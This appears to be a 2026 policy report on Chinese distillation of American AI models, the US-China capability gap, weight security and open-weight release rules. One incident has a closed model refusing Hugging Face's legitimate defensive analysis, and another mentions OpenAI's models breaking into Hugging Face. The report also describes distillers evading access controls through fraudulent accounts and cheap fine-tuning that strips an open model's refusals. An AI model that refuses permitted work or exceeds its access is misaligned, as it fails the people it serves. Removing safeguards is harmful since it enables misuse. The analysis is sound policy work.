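AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and could reuse the examples without going back to OpenAI.

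The teacher model can also be used to grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric. A student model can then learn from the grades by trial and error, even where the teacher never wrote an answer to copy.

Distillation is an ordinary technique. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and university researchers often distil commercial ones.

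### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that the companies had collected the tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was "likely" aware.

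Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese developers use resellers known as transfer stations, which hide where requests come from. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. The agencies say the companies also share premium subscriptions among teams and automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks them.

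The advisory lists American models for each company, but its strongest claim, that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy, goes beyond that evidence. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale shows how much the companies wanted the answers, but not how much the answers improved their own models.

The dates in one of the lists also cannot be right. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have been thinking of later updates to V3.

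The agencies have a stronger case about DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million. Stan (2026) recalls in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that this figure convinced markets a frontier model could be built cheaply. The agencies object that it omits the value of distilled data. DeepSeek itself had said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

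Anthropic has published more detail about its own cases. It traced accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other data attached to requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from an American think tank that studies technological competition, collects the company's counts:

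| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Programming, data analysis, operating a computer |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |

SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified these numbers. They are also a poor guide to how much a campaign benefits the people running it, since the Shanghai researchers built a useful training set from about 5,000 answers. Other accusations have less evidence behind them. OpenAI linked part of another campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that the company offered no hard evidence.

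The agencies recommend that American companies look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, share what they find with one another and with cloud providers, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that those answers are less useful as training data.

Information sharing is the easiest measure to support. Toner says company lawyers limit it for fear of breaking competition law, and she asks the Justice Department to clarify what the law allows. Sharing would also help companies catch hackers and fraudsters.

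Altered answers could do harm if a company misidentifies a user. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that all the common ways of extracting a model's reasoning also have innocent uses. An outside safety tester may send thousands of similar prompts and ask for the reasoning behind each answer, much as a distiller would. If the company secretly gave that tester worse answers, the tester would unknowingly publish false results about the model. Companies could exempt registered testers, but that would give them some control over who tests their models.

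### Whether distillation is theft

AsiaOne reports that distillation is not illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors, so a company that trains a competing model on that output without permission breaks a contract. Toner says distillation might count as acquiring trade secrets improperly if it let a rival recreate a company's training data, but that remains a legal argument.

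American officials warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July that some distillation could be theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no firm commitment. China's Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that the practice was common in both countries. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that the American lab Thinking Machines used answers from a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to train its Inkling model.

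SCSP objects to systematic copying that relies on deception or on bypassing access controls, but not to distillation itself. This distinction is more useful to a legislator than the word "theft", because a law against fraudulent accounts would not affect university research or Google's Gemini Flash, both of which a law against distillation would threaten.

### How much of China's progress it explains

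A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner thinks distillation gives a clear boost but is unlikely to be the main cause. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who, in July, pointed to the lack of evidence that Moonshot had distilled its latest model. Some of them stressed its technical innovations.

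American labs have an interest in attributing a rival's success to copying, while Chinese companies have an interest in attributing it to their own skill. SCSP concedes that benchmark scores can't settle the matter because they don't show where an ability came from. It roughly estimates from one broad index that the gap between the best American and Chinese models grew from about 3 points to about 9 between January and November 2025, when several of the alleged campaigns were already under way. Distillation was evidently not enough to close the gap that year, although the gap might have grown more without it.

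A better test would be to train the same student model twice, once with answers from American models and once without, and compare the results. Chinese companies could do this, but they have little reason to publish it. Until someone publishes such a test, a policy that relies on blocking distillation to slow China down depends on an effect of unknown size. Toner fears that companies might put so much effort into blocking distillation that they neglect other threats, such as Chinese use of their models for cyberattacks.

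Even a hawk who accepts the official's view should distinguish distillation from the theft of an automated researcher. Distillation helps a country follow closely but helps it much less in overtaking, because a student model depends on its teacher for new material. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

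### What distillation means for misuse

Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It has a commercial reason to say so, but the way distillation works supports the warning. A distilled model learns only what is in the answers it trains on, and a developer that wants a better programming model collects answers about programming and has no reason to collect refusals. Distillation also doesn't copy the classifiers and account checks that the original's company runs. Whether the distilled model refuses dangerous requests then depends on how careful its own developer is.

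The teacher model's safeguards still partly limit what distillation can copy. If Claude refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, the distiller gets no explanation to train on. General skills are harder to withhold, since the programming and reasoning that customers pay for are also useful for hacking. Distillation is therefore more likely to spread hacking skills than detailed knowledge of biological weapons, provided the teacher's filters work.

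The danger also depends on whether the developer publishes the student's weights. If the company keeps them private, it still gains on its American rivals, but criminals can use the model only through the company's service. If it publishes them, as many Chinese companies do, the copied skills become available to everyone. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* cites an analysis that found Russian military developers adapting Chinese open-weight models for use in Ukraine. A hawk would object to the copying in either case, while someone worried only about misuse would object mainly to the publication.

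The surest defence against distillation is for a developer to keep its most capable model for internal use, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't query. Doing so would protect the lead, but customers, researchers and the public would know least about the most capable models. A policy that encourages developers to hold models back would therefore need to give auditors or the government access to them.

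The table sets out what each goal implies for the four assets.

| Asset | Keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading | Keeping a lead over China |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Lock up any model more dangerous than those free to download | Lock up every frontier model, above all one that can automate AI research |
| Insights | Protect the few that make a free model much more dangerous | Protect most of them until rivals find them independently |
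| Outputs | Refuse dangerous requests, whoever makes them | Stop Chinese labs from collecting answers in bulk |
| Safety findings | Publish, except for details that would help an attacker | Publish test results, but keep methods that also improve the product |

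## Estimating how much time security buys when Chinese models can be downloaded

Securing a model's weights delays other people only until they can get an equally capable model another way, and in 2026 the easiest way has been to download one from a Chinese company. The time security can buy therefore depends on the capability gap, which is the number of months by which one country's or developer's best model trails another's. For someone who wants to misuse AI, the relevant gap is between the best open-weight model and the best private one. For a Chinese laboratory, it is the gap between American and Chinese models, whether or not anyone publishes the weights.

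### Estimates from R1 to GLM-5.4

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which rivalled OpenAI's month-old o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap between open and private models was smallest around that time. R1 changed expectations, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for anything of economic value, whereas two Chinese models from the summer of 2026 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic its money.

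Z.ai released GLM-5.2 that summer, on 16 June. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, then put the performance gap between Chinese and American models at 6%, down from 9% in May and 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one ranking of front-end coding, which means building the visible part of a website. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that estimates of a 6- to 12-month lead had until then reassured American policymakers.

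Government testers reached a more sober view a week later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks in which a model must turn a known flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser into an attack. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the victim's machine, while the most capable models achieved it on 20 tasks on average. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

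In August, GLM-5.3 came much closer to Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) had reported a record-low gap of about 3%.

In November, however, there were signs that Chinese models were falling further behind. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on the 23rd, but its larger successor, GLM-5.5, was late. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) attributes the delay partly to better American defences against distillation. It also says Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing abroad. Both claims come from unnamed people familiar with the companies. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models may trail by as much as nine months.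 Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend on a broad index of ability. Unless a Chinese release makes a similar jump, the gap will widen.

### How Epoch AI and CAISI measure the gap

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best models in the world from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The gap for each day is the time since the last date when the world's best model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day.

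The rule favors open models. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and they counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those samples. When they required it to have the higher score outright, the gap grew from four months to six. The gap can also be estimated from the average score difference, which was 8 points. Epoch AI has found that the best score rises by about 14 points a year, so an 8-point rise takes nearly seven months.

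The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloads the Chinese models and tests them itself on servers it controls. It then uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together from the record of which models solved which tasks. A 400-point gain on the resulting scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to about 91%. CAISI then finds the American model closest in ability to each Chinese model and compares their release dates.

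CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model on par overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and on par in hacking with Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. In the spring, CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* separately estimates that GLM-5.2's hacking ability is four months behind on short, narrow tasks and seven months behind on long attacks against simulated networks. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

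The newest figure, the 6 to 7 months Barry found for GLM-5.3 in October, is also for hacking. It comes from an index of about fifteen benchmarks, which Ho says mostly test how well a model can build attacks.

| When | Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the frontier, overall | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open models with the frontier, overall, January to May | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
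| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 with American models, overall | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 with American models, hacking | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 with private models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 with private models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures come from different tests and counting rules, so the table cannot show whether the gap grew or shrank over the year. Epoch AI compared US and Chinese models, rather than open and private ones, and found an average gap of 7 months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 months.

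### Why benchmark gaps can mislead

Many public tests have become too easy to separate the best models. In CAISI's testing, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 99.5% for Mythos Preview. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. The average gap across many easy tests will be small however many months separate the models, which is a reason to distrust gaps of 3% or 6%.

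Developers can also tune a model to public tests, or accidentally train it on questions and answers that have spread online. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found open models 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private data, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. If that still holds, most published figures understate the gap.

Models are also released at intervals, not continuously. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a trailing model therefore rarely scores exactly the same as an earlier leading one, so the analyst has to choose between the nearest leading model above, the nearest below, and a smooth line through them all. In AISI's hacking tests, which Clark (2026) cites in *Import AI 465*, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. When CAISI tested the Chinese model in April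 2026, the estimated lag was therefore eight months or five, depending on which of the two it was matched to.

The gap also grows each day until the next open release. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October result as a comparison with the top private models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Measured from GLM-5.3's release in August instead, the gap to those same models is roughly five months. Policymakers who need a single number should specify whether they mean the gap on release day or the average over the year.

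The most important problem for security is that an overall score may not track the ability that makes a model dangerous. Kimi K3 led a ranking for web design in the same month that it failed all 41 tests of full code execution. A legislator worried about hacking or biological weapons needs to know the gap in that specific ability, which these estimates do not give.

### The calculation

A gap of 6 to 7 months is a reasonable working figure. It is the newest estimate, and it agrees with the result of a very different test from September. In that test, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, open models trailed by about seven months at using photographs to work out how to assemble IKEA furniture.

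If a Chinese laboratory steals an American model on the day it comes out and needs one month to get it running, it gains 5 to 6 months, because it would otherwise have waited 6 to 7 months for a Chinese model of the same ability. Security also delays criminals who steal nothing and wait for a model they can download. If the American model would otherwise have leaked on its first day, that delay is at most 6 to 7 months.

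| Capability gap | Time a rival gains by theft | Longest delay for someone who waits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 5 months | 6 months |
| 7 months | 6 months | 7 months |
| 9 months | 8 months | 9 months |

The month allowed for deployment is a guess. A state laboratory with spare servers might need a week, while a gang that has never run a trillion-weight model might need much longer or have to sell the file to someone who can use it. If deployment takes at least as long as the gap, the thief gains nothing by stealing the model.

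A rival gains more time, 8 to 9 months, if it steals the model early enough to get it running three months sooner, while the developer is still using the model only internally.

The delay also has to be multiplied by the chance that security prevents a theft. In the earlier invented comparison of two security programmes, option A cut the chance of a non-state theft from 20% to 5%. If the gap is seven months and the thief would have published the model at once, option A adds an average of 0.15 × 7, or about one month, of delay. Option B cut the chance of state theft from 60% to 40%, which preserves an average of 0.20 × 6, or 1.2 months, of the American lead. These averages look small, but a lab gets the benefit again with each new model, and the actual loss in any one case would be either nothing or about half a year.

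### What falling costs add

People who download a capable model still have to pay to run it. Ament and colleagues spent about $1,000 on computing for each attack that GLM-5.3 built against Firefox. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the same rate applied to these attacks, each would cost about $224 after seven months, the length of the gap, about $77 after one year, and about $6 after two.

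The 13-fold yearly decline is in the cost of using a model, not of training one, so it does not by itself help Chinese companies match the American frontier sooner. It affects how many people can afford an attack once those companies have caught up. A thief who has to choose targets when each attack costs $1,000 can try thousands of them at $6 each. The rate comes from benchmarks, and nobody knows whether it holds for attacks on software whose makers keep repairing it.

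Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a good home computer were also no more than a year behind the frontier. An attacker who avoids rented servers because the provider might notice may therefore have to wait somewhat longer than the gap suggests, but not many years. Security delays the first cheap attacks, and after that the number of possible attackers grows quickly whether or not anyone has stolen model weights.

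### Whether a small gap makes weight security pointless

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open models had made it pointless to debate restricting Mythos. Uren interpreted a joint warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, to mean that the agencies believed it was no longer possible to keep AI's hacking abilities in the right hands. The same reasoning can be used to argue against spending on weight security, because protection strong enough to stop a state is expensive, slows research, and delays the state by a few months at most, and the money might do more good if spent on fixing software.

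This is hard to rebut as a case against permanent denial, but it was premature as a description of June. The best open model then, GLM-5.2, earned 21% of the available points in CAISI's test of building attacks, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview. Open models took about two more months to come close. Even a delay of a few months has some value when defenders can use it, and the partners in Project Glasswing were still finding and fixing flaws during that time.

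Security may also gain more time than the published gap suggests. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, and it warns that leading labs do not always release their most capable ones. A thief inside a lab's network could take a model that outsiders have never tested. But Chinese companies hold models back too. Alibaba, for example, offers Qwen3-Max only as an online service, so China's best private model may be ahead of anything that people can download. Unreleased American models therefore clearly lengthen a criminal's wait for a downloadable equivalent, but their effect on the gap between the two countries depends on what each side is holding back.

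A short lead could also matter more if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a new American model doubles the pace of research in any lab that has it, and the nearest Chinese lab is seven months behind. If the model stays secure, the American lab will have done fourteen months' worth of ordinary research by the time the Chinese lab builds an equal. If a thief copies the model on the first day and the Chinese lab has it running a month later, the American lab will be only two months' worth ahead. Security would then protect twelve months' worth of research, compared with six if the model didn't speed up research.

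The doubling is invented, and the example assumes that both labs can use the model equally well, which is probably false. Research also takes computing power, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A poorer lab would therefore gain less from the stolen model.

The weakest reply is that Chinese companies won't publish models with the most dangerous abilities. Kimi K3's failures in July seemed to support it, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that Chinese models have stayed consistently behind American ones in hacking in CAISI's record since early 2025. But within weeks Z.ai published GLM-5.3, even though it can build complete attacks. The published models also don't reliably refuse dangerous requests. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 turned down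 most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused to do the practical work of building an attack, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. A company or the Chinese government could still decide to hold back a model that gives real help with biological weapons, but no release so far shows where they would draw that line.

### The answer for each goal

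Weight security helps keep dangerous capabilities from spreading only until an open-weight model is just as dangerous. At the current gap, that is a delay of at most 6 to 7 months. For Mythos Preview's hacking skills, it could have been a little under five months from the announcement. A lab can reasonably protect a new model as strongly as possible at first, then stop paying for the extra protection once a downloadable model catches up. If open models matched the best private ones within a month of release on unpublished tests of the most serious tasks, the case for this spending would mostly disappear and the money should go to defences. If Chinese developers instead withheld the weights of their most dangerous models, a stolen American model could become the main source for criminals, and security might delay them by years.

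Security is worth more for keeping a lead over China, even if every Chinese lab publishes its weights, because the theft that matters is of something no Chinese lab has. At the current gap, a stolen model would gain a rival 5 to 6 months, and considerably more if the thief took it before release or used it to automate research. The case for security would be weaker if a Chinese lab turned out to have a private model as good as the best unreleased American one, since little except the methods would be left to steal, or if careful measurements inside the labs showed that new models barely speed up research. The delays reported in November may be starting to widen the gap, which would make American weights a more valuable target and call for stronger protection.

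## Deciding which American models to release openly

If the United States wants to keep its lead over China, it has reason to lock up its best weights. It also has reason to want the world's companies to build on American models, and many of those companies want weights they can download. But publishing a model's weights gives Chinese laboratories, and everyone else, the same file that a security programme is meant to withhold. Nonproliferation, by contrast, conflicts with open release only when the model is dangerous.

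### The House committees' investigation

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In a seven-month investigation, the committees obtained documents and briefings from three companies, received classified briefings, and consulted AI developers, security executives and federal agencies. John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, had also co-sponsored the 2025 bill against weight theft, so he wants American companies to guard some weights more closely and release others openly.

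The three companies were case studies, not a representative sample. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the main figures. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each costing at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 on a model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the model.

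The chairmen concluded that the United States has no open-weight model that competes at the price and performance businesses want. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), their report cites a ranking in which the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The report also says Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the previous year.

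The chairmen fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei, whose cheap network equipment spread so widely that Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. Their own evidence only partly supports this comparison. DoorDash said it might need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could switch models almost immediately in most of its other uses. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer changes the terms for newer versions. But people can adapt and rename a model, which makes it harder to trace than network equipment.

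*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report's 12 recommendations. They include an American open-weight initiative, an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, the chairmen also want the government to use American open-weight models and give their developers access to federal computing. Developers may need the help because they could struggle to make money from models they give away. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, paid nothing to the Chinese companies whose models they use.

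An openly released American model good enough to replace the Chinese ones would also be available to the Chinese military. According to IANS, the committees found that the Chinese military had sought to use four Chinese companies' models on an isolated network. An American open-weight model could run there just as well, and a licence prohibiting military use would be hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

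### Arguments for publishing American weights

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open release. According to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), startups can build on open models without depending on one supplier, organisations can use them with data too sensitive to send to an outside company, and researchers need the weights for rigorous experiments. The plan also says open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in parts of business and research. It lets each developer decide whether to publish and offers support, such as easier access to computing for startups and academics. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reports that some members of the administration worried about China benefiting from shared American knowledge.

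The geostrategic argument depends on how open models spread. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a congressional commission on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements that attract more users. By March 2026, developers had made over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) points out that a country worried about its sovereignty may also prefer a model it can control to a contract with an American provider. A better American model may not be an adequate substitute if it is available only as an online service.

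In July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, reports spread that US officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft responded by organising an industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations eventually signed, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. The letter argues that open weights widen access, increase competition and give customers more control. It also argues, on security grounds, that closed models can be breached too and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

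One incident that summer supports the point about defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face first asked an American closed model to analyse the attack. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* recounts that the model misclassified the request as hacking and refused it, so Hugging Face ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead. A closed model with an access programme for defenders might have worked as well, but only if Hugging Face had already joined the programme.

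The argument that closed models can be breached is weaker. A stolen model usually goes to one thief at first, while anyone can download a published one. The letter also compares open weights with open-source software, whose users can find a faulty line of code and fix it. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, and the signatories concede that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Many signatories also profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and DoorDash uses them in its business.

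Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*). Safety researchers often have to inspect or alter a model's weights to learn why it misbehaves. A months-old model is good enough for much of this work, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the newest models. Developers could let outside researchers study the newest models inside the company without publishing the weights.

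### The warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, though neither asks for a general ban. OpenAI publishes an open model itself and says openness should operate within a national framework, but Axios reports that the company has not explained how that would work.

Anthropic did not sign the industry letter. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, which it could do without publishing anything. He also fears that criminals or terrorists will misuse powerful models, and he thinks open weights may be riskier for such misuse because nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

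Amodei disputes the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a future model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and delivering a defence would take years. There is already some evidence that hackers misuse open models. The House report says someone broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This case and the Hugging Face case show that both attackers and defenders use open models, but they don't show which side gains more.

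David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, says rules on open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which large companies use regulation to keep out competitors. Closed-model companies would benefit from such rules because free models compete with their products. That is a reason to check their claims, but some of the evidence comes from testers who sell no models, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which easily got past an open model's refusals.

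A law could reduce the advantage it gives large companies by exempting less capable models, including most of those from startups and universities. This would only partly answer Sacks's objection, because the rules would still apply to a new company whose free model was good enough to threaten the leading companies' profits.

### Releasing models behind the frontier

The usual compromise is to publish older or weaker models and keep the newest closed. If American companies are seven months ahead, one that published its best model immediately would save a Chinese laboratory up to seven months. Waiting four months would reduce that to at most three. Waiting all seven would help the laboratory little, but by then the model would be no better than what Chinese companies already had. An open American model that attracts users by being more capable than any Chinese model therefore also helps Chinese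 laboratories catch up.

American developers can avoid some of this conflict by competing on price, speed or trust. Amazon tried this with Ergo, an open-weight model it released on 1 December 2026. Customers had asked for one from an American provider, according to *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026).

The table compares Ergo with Moonshot's latest open model and two closed OpenAI models, using scores that Amazon (2026) published. Each score is the percentage of tasks a model completed on its first attempt.

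| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 (previous generation) | GPT-6 Astra (newer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's private software tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 55.3 | 80.8 |
| Amazon's private very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 7.3 | 44.9 |
| DeepSWE, a public coding test | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.2 | 71.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science, a public science test | 21.3 | 35.7 | 6.3 | 67.9 |

The release looks fairly safe for the American lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks, so Chinese laboratories already had a comparable model. They may still learn something from Ergo's design, because it finished Amazon's software tasks in an average of 14.3 minutes, compared with 21.7 for Kimi, at slightly lower cost. Some of that speed may come from Amazon's own chips, which laboratories would not get by downloading the model.

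Ergo also helps address the weakness the House chairmen had identified 11 days earlier. It ranked first among American open models on all seven coding benchmarks that Amazon reported. It is not yet known whether businesses will switch to it from Chinese models.

The nonproliferation case is less clear. Amazon's comparison covers programming, science and office work but not hacking or biological weapons. Ergo also beat GPT-5.5 on all 12 of its benchmarks, and the UK institute had counted GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Coding scores do not measure hacking directly, so Ergo may be less dangerous than GPT-5.5. But a model well behind the frontier can still be dangerous, so knowing that it is behind is no substitute for testing it.

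### Three possible thresholds

A policy could let developers publish a model's weights once the model reaches a certain age, once a rival has published the weights of an equally capable model, or once tests find no serious danger. The table applies each rule to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026.

| Rule | When it would have allowed publication | Aim it suits best |
|---|---|---|
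| The model is seven months old | 7 November 2026 | Keeping a lead over China |
| A rival has published an equal | Around late August 2026, when GLM-5.3 came close in hacking | Getting the world to build on American models |
| Tests find no serious danger | Not yet, because the model can build attacks | Keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading |

The age rule is easy to check, and it protects the lead if the wait is as long as the capability gap. But the gap changes over time and differs between abilities. After seven months, Chinese laboratories might have matched a model at programming but not at speeding up AI research. A hawk would do better to base the decision on what those laboratories can already do, although outsiders can only estimate how capable their unreleased models are.

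The rule about rivals lets American companies compete, since withholding a model achieves little when an equivalent is already free. But it also lets the least careful publisher set the standard for everyone. A rival model that matches an American one in one ability may lag in another, so GLM-5.3 would not justify publishing an American model that was much better at biology. Even releasing a model that is equal in every ability adds some risk if it is cheaper or easier to use.

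Under a danger test, it doesn't matter who made the model or how old it is. A company could publish a harmless model on the first day, even if that saved Chinese laboratories seven months. It might also have to withhold a dangerous model long after a similar Chinese one was free to download. Safety advocates could relax the test then, but they would want evidence that releasing the American model too would add little danger.

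A legislature can combine these rules. It could forbid the publication of any model found dangerous in testing and otherwise leave the choice to developers, as the Action Plan does. If the government gave open-weight developers free computing, it could require that the models it supported be no more capable than those Chinese laboratories could already build. This would give hawks some protection for the American lead without a general ban on publishing harmless models.

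### How tiered release and testing can fail

Under tiered release, a developer widens access in steps as it gathers evidence that the model is safe. It might start with vetted users, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, then sell general access with safeguards, then share the weights with approved researchers, and finally make the weights public. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers publish a model only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate its risks.

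The developer can reverse any of these steps until the weights leave its control. Sharing the weights with researchers is therefore already a serious risk. Meta did this with LLaMA in 2023, and the weights leaked. Tiers also work poorly while they remain voluntary, because one company can publish what another considers too dangerous. And a developer that decides who counts as a trusted researcher can exclude its critics.

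Tests before release have to measure what a model can do after someone removes its safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report says an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Testing only the original model's refusals would not have revealed this drop.

Even a careful test can miss abilities that people discover later, and by then the developer cannot recall the weights. Özcan and colleagues also describe research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training, and standard tests sometimes failed to detect it. A regulator could require a margin of safety by blocking the release of models that come close to a dangerous level, but a wide margin would also block some harmless models that researchers and businesses could use.

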